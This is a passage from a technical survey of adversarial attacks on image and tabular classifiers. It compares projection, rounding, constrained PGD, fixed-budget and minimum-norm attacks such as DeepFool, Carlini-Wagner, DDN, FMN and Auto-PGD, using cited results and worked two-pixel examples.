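"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" warns that projection can work poorly with optimizers that use momentum, and all the runs compared here used Adam, which does. Projection still gave slightly smaller perturbations than tanh for f_1 and f_6, and clipping in the objective was clearly worse than either. The conflict between projection and momentum is real, but it seems to have done little harm here. The paper's final ℓ2 attack nevertheless uses tanh.

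### Can projection undo an attack's progress?

Lin and colleagues object to projection for a different reason. The loss does not account for the clipping that follows each step, so its gradient may keep pointing outside the ball while the adversarial examples inside it lie in another direction. Projection may then hinder misclassification.

For ℓ∞, I think the objection is weaker than it sounds. A signed step without memory moves every pixel in a direction that raises the loss, and clipping can shorten or cancel a pixel's movement but can't reverse it. The step therefore still raises the loss as long as the loss is nearly linear over the step. In the earlier example with two pixels, the third step would have lowered the margin from 0.020 to −0.060 without the projection, and it lowered the margin to −0.032 with it. Interaction between pixels can seriously hurt the attack only if the loss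 is curved, so that changing one pixel helps only if another changes too, and the projection cancels the other change.

Their alternative, Constrained Gradient Descent, lets the path leave the ball and charges for it. A pixel's overrun is its distance beyond the nearer end of its allowed interval, or zero if it is inside, and the attack minimises

w · (classification loss) + (1 − w) · (sum of squared overruns).

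The weight w starts at 0.1. The attack halves w whenever the point is more than a threshold distance from the ball, and this threshold shrinks during the run. In every iteration, the attack still clips a copy of the current point and tests whether the copy fools the model.

With the same loss and 100 iterations, this attack found on average 0.3–1.3% more targeted adversarial examples than Auto-PGD, in 11–19% less time. It outperformed Auto-PGD in 139 of 140 sets of attempts on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. Its advantage was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset, defence and budget.

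The two attacks differ in more than projection, though. Constrained Gradient Descent uses Adam and the magnitude of the gradient, while Auto-PGD uses the gradient's sign. Lin and colleagues also searched for the best starting threshold for each defence (8ε for one, 5ε for another, 1.5ε for the rest), while Auto-PGD ran without tuning. Each attack also succeeded in some cases where the other failed. On one model, in 10,000 attempts, Constrained Gradient Descent succeeded on average 199 times where Auto-PGD failed, and the reverse happened 165 times. The results show that an attack can do well without projecting its path, but they don't show that projection limited Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein's larger starting balls also give the path more room early on, while keeping the projection.

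### Eight-bit pixels

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the actual feasible set is a grid with a spacing of 1/255. Gradient methods cannot move on a grid directly. Carlini and Wagner ignore the grid during the optimisation and round at the end. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, they search greedily through neighbouring grid points, changing one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their experiments.

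Rounding shifts a value by at most 1/510, or about 0.002, which rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1. It matters much more for attacks that find very small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner could fool a network on ImageNet by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Rounding can also break the norm constraint. Lin and colleagues choose ε as a multiple of 1/255, so that both ends of each pixel's interval lie on the grid. An ε of 0.031, which some papers use in place of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, allows a change of only 7/255 in an eight-bit image, because 8/255 is just over the limit. Under ℓ2, the small shifts from rounding add up across the image, and in the worst case they move a CIFAR-10 image by √3,072/510 ≈ 0.11, more than a fifth of the usual ε of 0.5.

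Lin and colleagues noticed that rounding could make successful adversarial examples from projected gradient descent fail. Their attack therefore tests a rounded and clipped copy of the current input in each iteration, but does not round the input it carries into the next iteration.

### Relations between features in tabular data

Nearly every small change to an image gives another valid image. A row in a table of loans is different, because the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount A, the interest rate R and the number of months M:

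I = A · R(1 + R)^M / ((1 + R)^M − 1).

An attack that changes the instalment and leaves the rest alone produces a loan that can't exist, however small the change.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, extended projected gradient descent (PGD) to handle rules that the input must satisfy. Their attack, constrained PGD (CPGD), gives each rule a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and otherwise grows with the violation. The penalty is max(0, a − b) for a rule a ≤ b, and |a − b| for a = b. If two rules must both hold, the attack adds their penalties, and if either is enough, it takes the smaller one. It then maximises the classification loss minus the sum of the penalties. A repair step handles the rules whose penalties the attack leaves out of the gradient, and the attack then projects the result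 onto the ball.

They attacked a neural network for loan applications and another for network traffic. The table shows the share of records for which each attack found a valid point within the budget, a misclassified point, and a point that was both:

| Data | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Projected gradient descent | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| | The same, then a constraint solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
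| | CPGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| | Genetic search | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Network traffic | Projected gradient descent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | The same, then a constraint solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | CPGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| | Genetic search | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plain attack's outputs all fooled the traffic classifier, but none was a possible traffic record. After a solver repaired them, all were valid but none fooled the classifier. The genetic search, which uses no gradients, did find valid adversarial records. CPGD found none, and Simonetto and colleagues suspect this is because the traffic data has 360 relations between features and the gradients of so many penalties point in different directions.

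Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tried to improve the gradient attack. Their version, CAPGD, adds momentum and step sizes that respond to the progress of the loss, starts once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball, and repairs the record in every iteration. The repair takes each rule of the form "this feature equals that expression" and recomputes the feature from the others. (They present the repair as new, although the 2021 formula already has one.) These are some of the robust accuracies, for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

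| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| Network traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

An invalid record counts here as correctly classified. CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records where no other gradient attack did, and on all 132 records where CPGD succeeded. Much of CPGD's weakness therefore came from its optimisation rather than from the constraints. On the traffic data, however, CAPGD failed on all five networks, and more gradient iterations didn't help. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) has since used CAPGD, alone and followed by the genetic search, against large pretrained models for tabular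 data.

The two papers also apply the last two operations in different orders. The 2021 formula projects after the repair, so the result is within the ε-ball but may break the rule again. The 2024 formula repairs after the projection, so the result may lie outside the ball.

### What an ℓp bound stands for

No formula can check whether the original label still holds for a changed input, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation instead. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that small changes under the chosen measure do not change the true class.

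The assumption can fail because a permitted change can alter an input's meaning and a forbidden one can preserve it. The ℓ2 perturbations of 3.47 in the MNIST table above are as large as turning twelve black pixels fully white, and twelve pixels in a row are probably enough to draw a stroke that turns some digits into others. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel leaves it the same digit but changes some pixels at its edges by nearly 1, far beyond any usual ℓ∞ budget.

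The right measure also depends on the data. If every feature is either 0 or 1, an ℓ∞ budget below 1 allows no changes and a budget of 1 allows every feature to change, so a limit on the number of changed features makes more sense. For malware, Carlini and colleagues point out that the size of the change may not matter as long as the program keeps its malicious behaviour. For tabular data, the bound is meant to keep a human reviewer from noticing the change. Simonetto and colleagues chose ℓ2 for this because it is the most established measure, but they note that nobody had compared the proposed measures with human judgements.

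Carlini and colleagues defend ℓp bounds mainly because their precision makes robustness a well-defined quantity that different researchers can try to measure. They accept that robustness inside an ℓp ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but argue that a model that isn't robust inside the ball almost certainly isn't robust to realistic attacks either. The network traffic classifier fits this argument, though only the genetic search could show that it does.

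## Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

An attacker wants a wrong label and a small perturbation, and the two aims usually conflict. Cinà and colleagues write this as a problem with two objectives. If the margin measures how close the classifier is to an error, the problem is

minimise ( m(x + δ, y), ‖δ‖ₚ ) over all δ with x + δ in [0,1]^d.

In general, no single perturbation δ minimizes both size and margin. The smallest, δ = 0, leaves the input unchanged, and the one with the lowest margin is usually large. To get a problem that an algorithm can solve, the attacker minimizes one quantity and constrains the other.

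### The two problems

A fixed-budget attack limits the size and lowers the margin. A minimum-norm attack requires an error and lowers the size.

| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises | m(x + δ, y), or −L(x + δ, y) for another loss | ‖δ‖ₚ |
| Subject to | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0,1]^d | m(x + δ, y) ≤ 0 and x + δ in [0,1]^d |
| The attacker chooses | the norm and ε | the norm |
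| Returns | a point within ε of x, misclassified or not | a misclassified point and its distance from x, or nothing |

FGSM, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent are fixed-budget attacks. Dong and colleagues call the perturbations these attacks produce "constrained" and those from minimum-norm attacks "optimized".

The minimum-norm problem is harder for gradient methods because it requires finding the nearest misclassified point, and no simple projection leads there. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that both constraints of the fixed-budget problem apply directly to δ, so a projection can enforce them.

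The earlier two-pixel example is small enough that both problems can be solved exactly. The margin was m = 0.1 − u − 0.2v + 10uv, where u and v are the changes to the pixels, and the norm was ℓ∞. The margin is linear in each change when the other is fixed, so its minimum within the budget is at a corner of the square |u|, |v| ≤ ε. That corner is (ε, ε) for ε below 0.02 and (ε, −ε) for ε above 0.02, where the margin is 0.1 − 0.8ε − 10ε².

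At ε = 0.1, the fixed-budget solution is therefore (0.1, −0.1), with a margin of −0.08. The minimum-norm solution is the point where the margin reaches zero:

0.1 − 0.8ε − 10ε² = 0, so ε = (−0.8 + √4.64)/20 ≈ 0.068.

It changes the pixels from 0.5 to about 0.568 and 0.432. The fixed-budget solution is well inside the region of errors, while the minimum-norm solution lies on the decision boundary, where rounding the pixels to eight bits could undo it.

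Papers differ on whether the constraint counts a tie as an error and on which label the adversarial example must avoid. The condition m ≤ 0 counts a tie as an error. With m < 0, there is strictly no closest adversarial example, because one can always move a little nearer to the boundary. In their appendix, Cinà and colleagues require a label different from the model's prediction at x, rather than from the true label y. The two requirements are the same if x is correctly classified. If x is already misclassified, the minimum distance is zero when the constraint uses y. It is positive when the constraint uses the model's prediction, and the attack may then end at the correct label.

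### What a distance settles

Let d* be the exact minimum distance, meaning the smallest size of any perturbation that satisfies both constraints. Then for every budget ε, an adversarial example within ε exists exactly when ε ≥ d*. The proof takes two steps:

- If ε ≥ d*, the closest adversarial example has size d*, which is at most ε, so it is within the budget.
- If ε < d*, a misclassified input within ε would have a size below d*, which contradicts the definition of d* as the smallest.

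The minimum norm of an adversarial perturbation determines, for every budget, whether an attack can succeed. Solving the fixed-budget problem exactly, with the margin as the loss, determines this for the chosen ε. Success at that ε also implies success at all larger budgets, and failure implies failure at all smaller ones.

Real attacks don't find the exact minimum. If an attack returns a misclassified input at distance d, that input is one of the candidates that d* minimizes over, so d* ≤ d. The result proves that an adversarial example exists at every ε ≥ d, but not whether one exists at a given ε < d, because d* could be on either side of ε. If the attack finds no adversarial example, the convention is d = ∞, which gives no finite upper bound on d*. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) uses the same inequality, d ≥ d*, for every gradient-based solver in its evaluation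 framework.

In the two-pixel example, the successful three-step run ended at (0.10, −0.04), a perturbation of size 0.10. This proves that d* is at most 0.10 but doesn't show whether a smaller budget would be enough. In fact, adversarial examples exist at sizes down to 0.068. FGSM fails on this image at every ε, so the distance measured with FGSM is infinite.

Computing d* exactly is possible for some networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that the problem is non-convex and NP-hard, and that exact methods based on mixed-integer programming require too much computation for large, normally trained networks. Minimum-norm attacks are heuristics for this problem and differ mainly in how they control the size of the perturbation.

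### DeepFool

DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary from a linear approximation and moves exactly that far. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier with two classes, for which the estimate is exact. If the score is w·x + b and its sign decides the class, the closest point of the boundary is

x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖₂²) w.

For a neural network with several classes, the attack repeats four operations, starting at x:

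1. For each class c other than the original prediction, compute how far its logit lags behind that of the predicted class, and the gradient of this gap.
2. Estimate the distance to the boundary with class c as the gap divided by the size of its gradient. For ℓ2 this is the gradient's ℓ2 norm, and for ℓ∞ its ℓ1 norm.
3. Pick the class with the smallest estimate and move to its approximate boundary.
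4. Stop if the label has changed.

The total perturbation is the sum of the steps. The steps tend to converge to a point on the boundary and not beyond it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total by 1.02 at the end.

In the two-pixel example, the first estimate is 0.1/1.2 = 0.083, so DeepFool moves up the diagonal to (0.083, 0.083). The margin there is still 0.069. The new gradient gives an estimate of 0.087 in the direction (+, −), so DeepFool moves to (0.170, −0.003), where the margin is −0.075. DeepFool stops there because the label has changed. The perturbation has size 0.170, two and a half times the true minimum.

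Each DeepFool step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, which may be far from x, and the method doesn't move the point back toward x after the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, but they regard its results as good approximations. On a small MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.20 times the length of the image vector, compared with 1.0 for FGSM and 0.25 for the older L-BFGS attack. The comparison with FGSM somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM had to use one ε for all images, the smallest that caused errors on 90% of them.

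Later attacks found much closer examples. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner measured a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.11 for DeepFool on MNIST and 1.36 for their own attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.85 and 0.17. (Their own figures take the closest result over all nine wrong classes.)

As published, DeepFool runs until it finds an adversarial example, with no limit on the number of steps. Implementations add a limit, and a run that reaches it ends without an adversarial example. DeepFool also divides by the gradient's size, so it needs a nonzero gradient, which is why it failed on Carlini and Wagner's defensively distilled networks.

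### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Carlini and Wagner remove the misclassification constraint and charge for breaking it. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is the objective f_6 from the earlier comparison, which is zero if the model predicts the target class and positive otherwise. The weight c > 0 sets the price of a wrong outcome relative to size. The earlier L-BFGS attack has the weight on the size instead, so there a larger c gives a smaller perturbation.

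If the exact minimiser of this sum is misclassified as the target, it is also the closest such input to the original. Every input with the target label has zero penalty, so a closer one would have a lower total. The weight therefore has to be large enough for the minimiser to be misclassified as the target, but in theory it has no upper limit.

In the two-pixel example, the sum ‖δ‖∞ + c · max(m, 0) equals 0.1c at the original image and 0.068 at the closest adversarial example. If c is below about 0.68, the minimum is at the original image and the attack fails. For every larger c, the minimum is at the closest adversarial example. But gradient descent needs a still larger c to move away from the original image. Near that image, the margin drops by at most 1.2 per unit of ‖δ‖∞, so the sum starts to fall only if c is above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83.

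In practice, a large c gives worse results because the size of the perturbation then has little effect on the optimisation. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations.

They therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. If a run produces an adversarial example, the next run uses a smaller c, and if not, a larger one. The attack keeps the closest adversarial example from all the runs. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best achieved with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Each image needs its own search. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

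The penalty doesn't work for ℓ∞ without a change. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest coordinate of δ, so its gradient pushes that one down and leaves a nearly equal one free to grow. On the next step the two change places, and the descent can go back and forth between them indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a charge on every coordinate that exceeds a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + sum over i of max(|δ_i| − τ, 0).

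The formula as printed has δ_i without the absolute value, which would leave negative changes unlimited. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. τ controls the size of the perturbation, and c only has to be large enough to cause the error. The attack starts with a very small c and doubles it until a run succeeds. If c passes a fixed limit, the attack stops and reports a failure.

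### Adjusting the budget during the run

A search over c repeats the whole optimisation for every value it tries. Rony and colleagues avoid this with the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which adjusts the size of the perturbation once per iteration. It works for ℓ2 and starts with δ = 0 and ε = 1. Each iteration does the following:

1. Add a step of length α to δ, in the direction of the gradient of cross-entropy.
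2. If the current point was adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ so that its length is exactly ε, then clip the pixels.

The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation. Its length, ε, depends on a yes-or-no test of whether the current point is adversarial. Once the direction has settled, ε alternates between values on either side of the boundary. One decrease and one increase together multiply ε by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, ε therefore shrinks by 0.25% every two iterations, a much finer adjustment than the 5% change in a single step. The attack returns the closest adversarial point it visited.

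If DDN never finds an adversarial point, ε grows by the same factor in every iteration, and the run ends with no adversarial example to return. The rule also limits how fast ε can adapt. With γ = 0.05, shrinking ε from 1 to 0.1 takes 45 iterations, even if every iterate is adversarial.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, changed the rule for ε and replaced the rescaling by a projection. In each iteration the attack sets ε in one of three ways:

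- Before the first success, ε is the current size plus the estimated distance to the boundary, m/‖∇ₓm‖. The norm of the gradient follows the same rule as in DeepFool.
- If the current point is adversarial, the attack records it if it is the closest so far, and multiplies ε by 1 − γ. It never lets ε exceed the best distance found.
- If the current point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, the attack multiplies ε by 1 + γ.

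It then takes a gradient step on the margin, whose length doesn't depend on the gradient's size, projects onto the ball of radius ε, and clips. Both γ and the step length shrink during the run, so the path settles near the boundary. The projection matters for norms other than ℓ2. It leaves perturbations inside the ball unchanged, whereas DDN rescales every perturbation to size ε, even smaller ones. Pintor and colleagues argue that this rescaling prevents the attack from exploring nearby points, especially under sparse norms.

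Suppose FMN runs on the two-pixel example with steps of length 0.05 and γ = 0.05, both held constant for simplicity. The first two points are still correctly classified. The third, (0.095, −0.034), is misclassified, with a margin of −0.021. Each iteration then reduces ε by 5%, and the gradient pushes the point into the corner (ε, −ε). The ninth iteration gives an adversarial example of size 0.070, close to the true minimum of 0.068. The tenth has ε = 0.066 and fails, so ε goes up again.

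FMN can also start from an input of another class. It then begins with a ten-step binary search on the line between x and this input to find an adversarial point near the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, presents a version that starts with ε = ∞, so the perturbation size is not limited in the first steps.

The best distance in FMN starts at infinity. If no point on the path is adversarial, the best distance remains infinite and the attack has failed for that input, regardless of the final value of ε.

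### The fast adaptive boundary attack

Croce and Hein designed their attack to keep DeepFool's linear steps and add a pull back towards x. At the current point x_t, the attack picks the nearest class boundary under the linear approximation, as DeepFool does, and then computes two projections onto it. One starts from x_t and the other from the original image x. Both stay inside the pixel range and are exact, whereas DeepFool, in Croce and Hein's description, projects and clips afterwards. The next point is a weighted average:

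x_{t+1} = (1 − a) · (projection of x_t) + a · (projection of x).

If D_t and D_0 are the distances from x_t and x to the approximate boundary, the weight is

a = min(D_t/(D_t + D_0), a_max).

When x_t is near the boundary, D_t and a are small. A small a makes sense here because the approximation was computed at x_t and is least reliable near x. The cap a_max limits the pull toward x when x_t is far from the boundary. The full method also steps slightly past the approximate boundary to cross the real one sooner.

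When the new point is misclassified, the attack records its distance from x if it is the smallest so far, then moves the point 10% of the way back towards x and continues from there. DeepFool instead stops as soon as the point is misclassified. After the last iteration, the attack makes up to three corrections along the line from the best point to x to bring the result closer to the boundary.

In the two-pixel example, with a_max = 0.1 and no extra distance past the boundary, the first step is the same as DeepFool's. The second step reaches a misclassified point with a perturbation of size 0.157, slightly smaller than DeepFool's 0.170. After the move back, the third step reduces the size to 0.113. Most of the gain in this example comes from continuing after the first success. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Croce and Hein found that the weighted average alone improved on DeepFool,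 and that it still helped after they added the backward step.

The attack has no step size to tune, and multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change its output. If it finds no adversarial example, the best distance stays infinite. Random restarts begin at points half the best distance found so far from the original input, or half a chosen threshold away if the attack hasn't succeeded yet.

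| Attack | Norms | What adjusts the size | If no point is adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | ℓp with p ≥ 1 | the estimated distance to the boundary, at each step | steps continue up to a limit |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | the weight c, and τ for ℓ∞ | c rises until the search ends |
| DDN | ℓ2 | a factor of 1 − γ or 1 + γ per iteration | ε grows until the run ends |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | the estimated distance, then a factor of 1 − γ or 1 + γ | best distance stays infinite |
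| Fast adaptive boundary | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | the pull towards x and the backward step | best distance stays infinite |

### Minimising the number of changed pixels

The ℓ0 count has no useful gradient because it stays constant when a changed pixel changes a little more and jumps when a pixel returns to its original value. In the two-pixel example, the minimum count is 1, since raising the first pixel alone by more than 0.1 causes an error.

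Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by eliminating pixels one at a time. Their ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack on all pixels, finds the pixel whose change contributed least to the error, and fixes it at its original value. It then runs the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It measures a pixel's contribution by multiplying the change by the gradient at that pixel. Fixing the pixel with the smallest change instead gave ℓ0 distances 1.5 times as high. The attack stops when the ℓ2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example, and the last successful set of pixels gives the distance. Carlini and Wagner say this set is minimal but possibly not the minimum. An earlier step may have fixed a pixel that a smaller set would have needed.

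For the ℓ0 norm, FMN's projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. The budget ε is then the maximum number of coordinates that can change, and the attack raises or lowers it in the usual way.

Cinà and colleagues also class σ-zero, an ℓ0 attack from 2024, as a minimum-norm attack. It optimises the perturbation using gradient steps that don't depend on the gradient's original length. In their benchmark, σ-zero found an adversarial example for every image on all five CIFAR-10 models. On one of these models, which has a certified defence, FMN under ℓ0 failed on 6.4% of the images, even though it could change any number of pixels.

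### Converting between the two kinds

A minimum-norm attack can also serve as a fixed-budget attack. It succeeds at budget ε if the distance d it finds is at most ε, and fails otherwise. Dong and colleagues implement this by returning the original image whenever d exceeds ε. One run per image is enough for every ε. Pintor and colleagues and Croce and Hein both present this as a main advantage of their attacks.

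A failure inferred from the distance can be wrong if the attack overestimates d*. In the two-pixel example, DeepFool's distance of 0.170 would count as a failure at ε = 0.1, even though three signed steps succeed at that budget. A minimum-norm attack that has settled near a poor local minimum doesn't search the rest of the ε-ball. If several attacks have run on the same image, the attacker can use the smallest distance they found, which is still an upper bound on d*.

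To find a minimum-norm perturbation with a fixed-budget attack, the attacker runs it at several values of ε and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. Cinà and colleagues start at ε = 1/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2, 10 for ℓ1 and 100 for ℓ0. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one of each, then use binary search between the two values. They allow ten runs in total and divide the computation among those runs.

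In the two-pixel example, each run of the basic iterative method takes four steps of 0.04. The attack fails at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and succeeds at 32/255. The four remaining runs succeed at 24/255, 20/255 and 18/255 and fail at 17/255. The search returns 18/255 ≈ 0.071, close to the true minimum of 0.068. No attack could succeed at 17/255, which is below that minimum, but the search can't establish this because a failed run doesn't rule out success by a stronger attack.

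Binary search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget succeeds at every larger one. This holds for an exact solver but might not for a real attack. Suppose the margin at distance s along FGSM's direction is 0.1 − s + 2s². A single step of size ε then causes an error only for ε between about 0.14 and 0.36. If the search doubles ε after each failure, it finds this range when it starts at 1/255 but misses it when it starts at 1, because it then tries only larger budgets.

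Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed something similar on real data, where FGSM failed to cause errors on all images of some datasets even at very large ε. Carlini and Wagner searched over ε for both FGSM and the basic iterative method and compared the results with their own ℓ∞ attack. The table gives the success rates for randomly chosen target classes and the mean ℓ∞ distances of the successes:

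| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a search over ε | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| Basic iterative method with a search over ε | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |

FGSM misses most targets at any budget, so searching over ε doesn't solve the problem. The same search with the iterative method performs almost as well as an attack designed for the minimum-norm problem. On CIFAR-10, for the easiest target class of each image, it found closer examples, at a mean distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for the minimum-norm attack.

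## Step counts, step sizes and query budgets

The number of steps T is part of an attack's definition, just as ε is. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that increasing projected gradient descent from 7 to 20 steps lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about four percentage points. A robust accuracy is therefore incomplete without a step count. Papers often include the count in the attack's name, as in PGD-20.

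With a fixed step size and the same starting point, a 100-step run begins with exactly the points of a 10-step run, so it does at least as well if a misclassified point anywhere on the path counts as a success. If the attack returns its last point, later steps can move a misclassified point back to the correct class. A longer run doesn't extend a shorter one when the step size depends on the number of steps T. The momentum method sets the step size to α = ε/T, so changing T changes every step. Auto-PGD's step-size schedule also depends on T.

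### How far T steps can reach

A signed step moves each coordinate by α or, where the gradient is zero, not at all. After T steps, no coordinate can be more than Tα from where it started. An attack that starts at x can therefore reach the edge of the ℓ∞ ball only if

Tα ≥ ε.

For ℓ2 steps of length α, the triangle inequality gives the same condition. An attack that doesn't meet it searches only a ball of radius Tα, even though the paper reports a larger ε.

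A random start makes the condition stricter, because a coordinate that starts at one edge of its allowed interval has to travel 2ε to reach the other. The 7-step attack on CIFAR-10 takes steps of 2 at ε = 8 (on pixel values up to 255), so a coordinate can travel at most 14 of the 16 units between the edges. About one coordinate in eight starts more than 14 units from the edge that would help the attack, so it can't reach that edge.

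Meeting the condition is not enough, because a coordinate gets to the edge in ε/α steps only if its gradient never changes sign. If k of the T steps go the wrong way, the coordinate ends at most (T − 2k)α from x, and the requirement becomes

(T − 2k)α ≥ ε.

The rule of Kurakin and colleagues, with α = 1 and T the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, leaves a little room for steps in the wrong direction. At ε = 8 it gives 10 steps, so a pixel can take one wrong step and still reach the edge of the ε-ball. From ε = 16 upwards, T = ε + 4, which allows two wrong steps however large ε is, or two out of 68 at ε = 64. The momentum method sets α = ε/T, so a pixel reaches the edge only if every step goes the right way.

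In the two-pixel example, with ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.04, three steps satisfy the condition, but the attack needs five to reach the best corner.

The condition is also uninformative for attacks that step along the raw gradient, since the length of each step is α times the gradient's size. Pintor and colleagues repeated such an evaluation of a defence that detects adversarial images, using 50 steps, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.031. Tα was sixteen times ε, but the gradients were so small that the attack made little progress, and robust accuracy stayed at 77%. With normalised gradients and 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

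### Auto-PGD's step-size rule

Large steps cross the feasible set quickly but overshoot narrow peaks of the loss, while small steps converge to the nearest peak. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to start with large steps and shorten them when progress slows, so the user chooses only the number of steps, T.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ ball. From any point in the ball, a signed step of that size moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to or past the edge of the ball, and projection brings it back to the edge. If the attack starts at x, its first step therefore gives the same result as FGSM. Later steps also add a quarter of the previous movement.

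The attack reviews the step size at checkpoints, which are fixed fractions p_j of T, rounded up to whole steps:

p_0 = 0, p_1 = 0.22, p_{j+1} = p_j + max(p_j − p_{j−1} − 0.03, 0.06).

The intervals start at 22% of the run and shrink by three percentage points each time, down to a minimum of 6%. For T = 100, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

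1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

At step 22, the first condition holds if at most 16 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects cycles that the first misses. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises by 1 three times and then falls by 3, it rises in exactly 75% of the 16 steps between checkpoints 41 and 57, but the best loss never improves.

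After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. This helps with the earlier loss s − 2s², where signed steps of 0.1 ended up alternating between 0.2 and 0.3, on either side of the peak. The loss is the same at both points, so it no longer rises and the first condition eventually applies. The attack returns to 0.2 and takes a step of 0.05, which lands on the peak. (This leaves out the momentum.)

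A run with T = 1,000 has its first checkpoint at step 220. If it has the same start as the 100-step run, the two are identical for 22 steps and may differ after that.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with projected gradient descent (PGD) with momentum on four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and Auto-PGD with step budgets T between 25 and 1,000. Auto-PGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss for every T. With a larger T, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, while the fixed-step runs levelled off at lower values.

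The advantage was less consistent in a wider test on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step variants on 32 of them with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit difference and 35 with DLR. It lost mainly on models with uninformative gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. Shortening the steps probably hurts on such models, because the gradients don't give a local search a reliable direction. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, no first-ranked attack used a fixed step size, though the basic iterative method came third for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

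### Random restarts

A random restart runs the whole attack again on the same input from a new random starting point. With R restarts, the attack succeeds on the input if at least one of the R runs does. One success is enough because a single adversarial example within ε proves that the model can be fooled there, and the failed runs don't count against it. (This presumes a model that always gives the same answer for the same input.)

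If one run succeeds on an input x with probability q, then at least one of R independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. For q = 0.3 and R = 5, this is 0.83. For q = 0, it is 0 for every R, so restarts don't help. They also don't help the basic iterative method, which always starts at x and repeats the same path.

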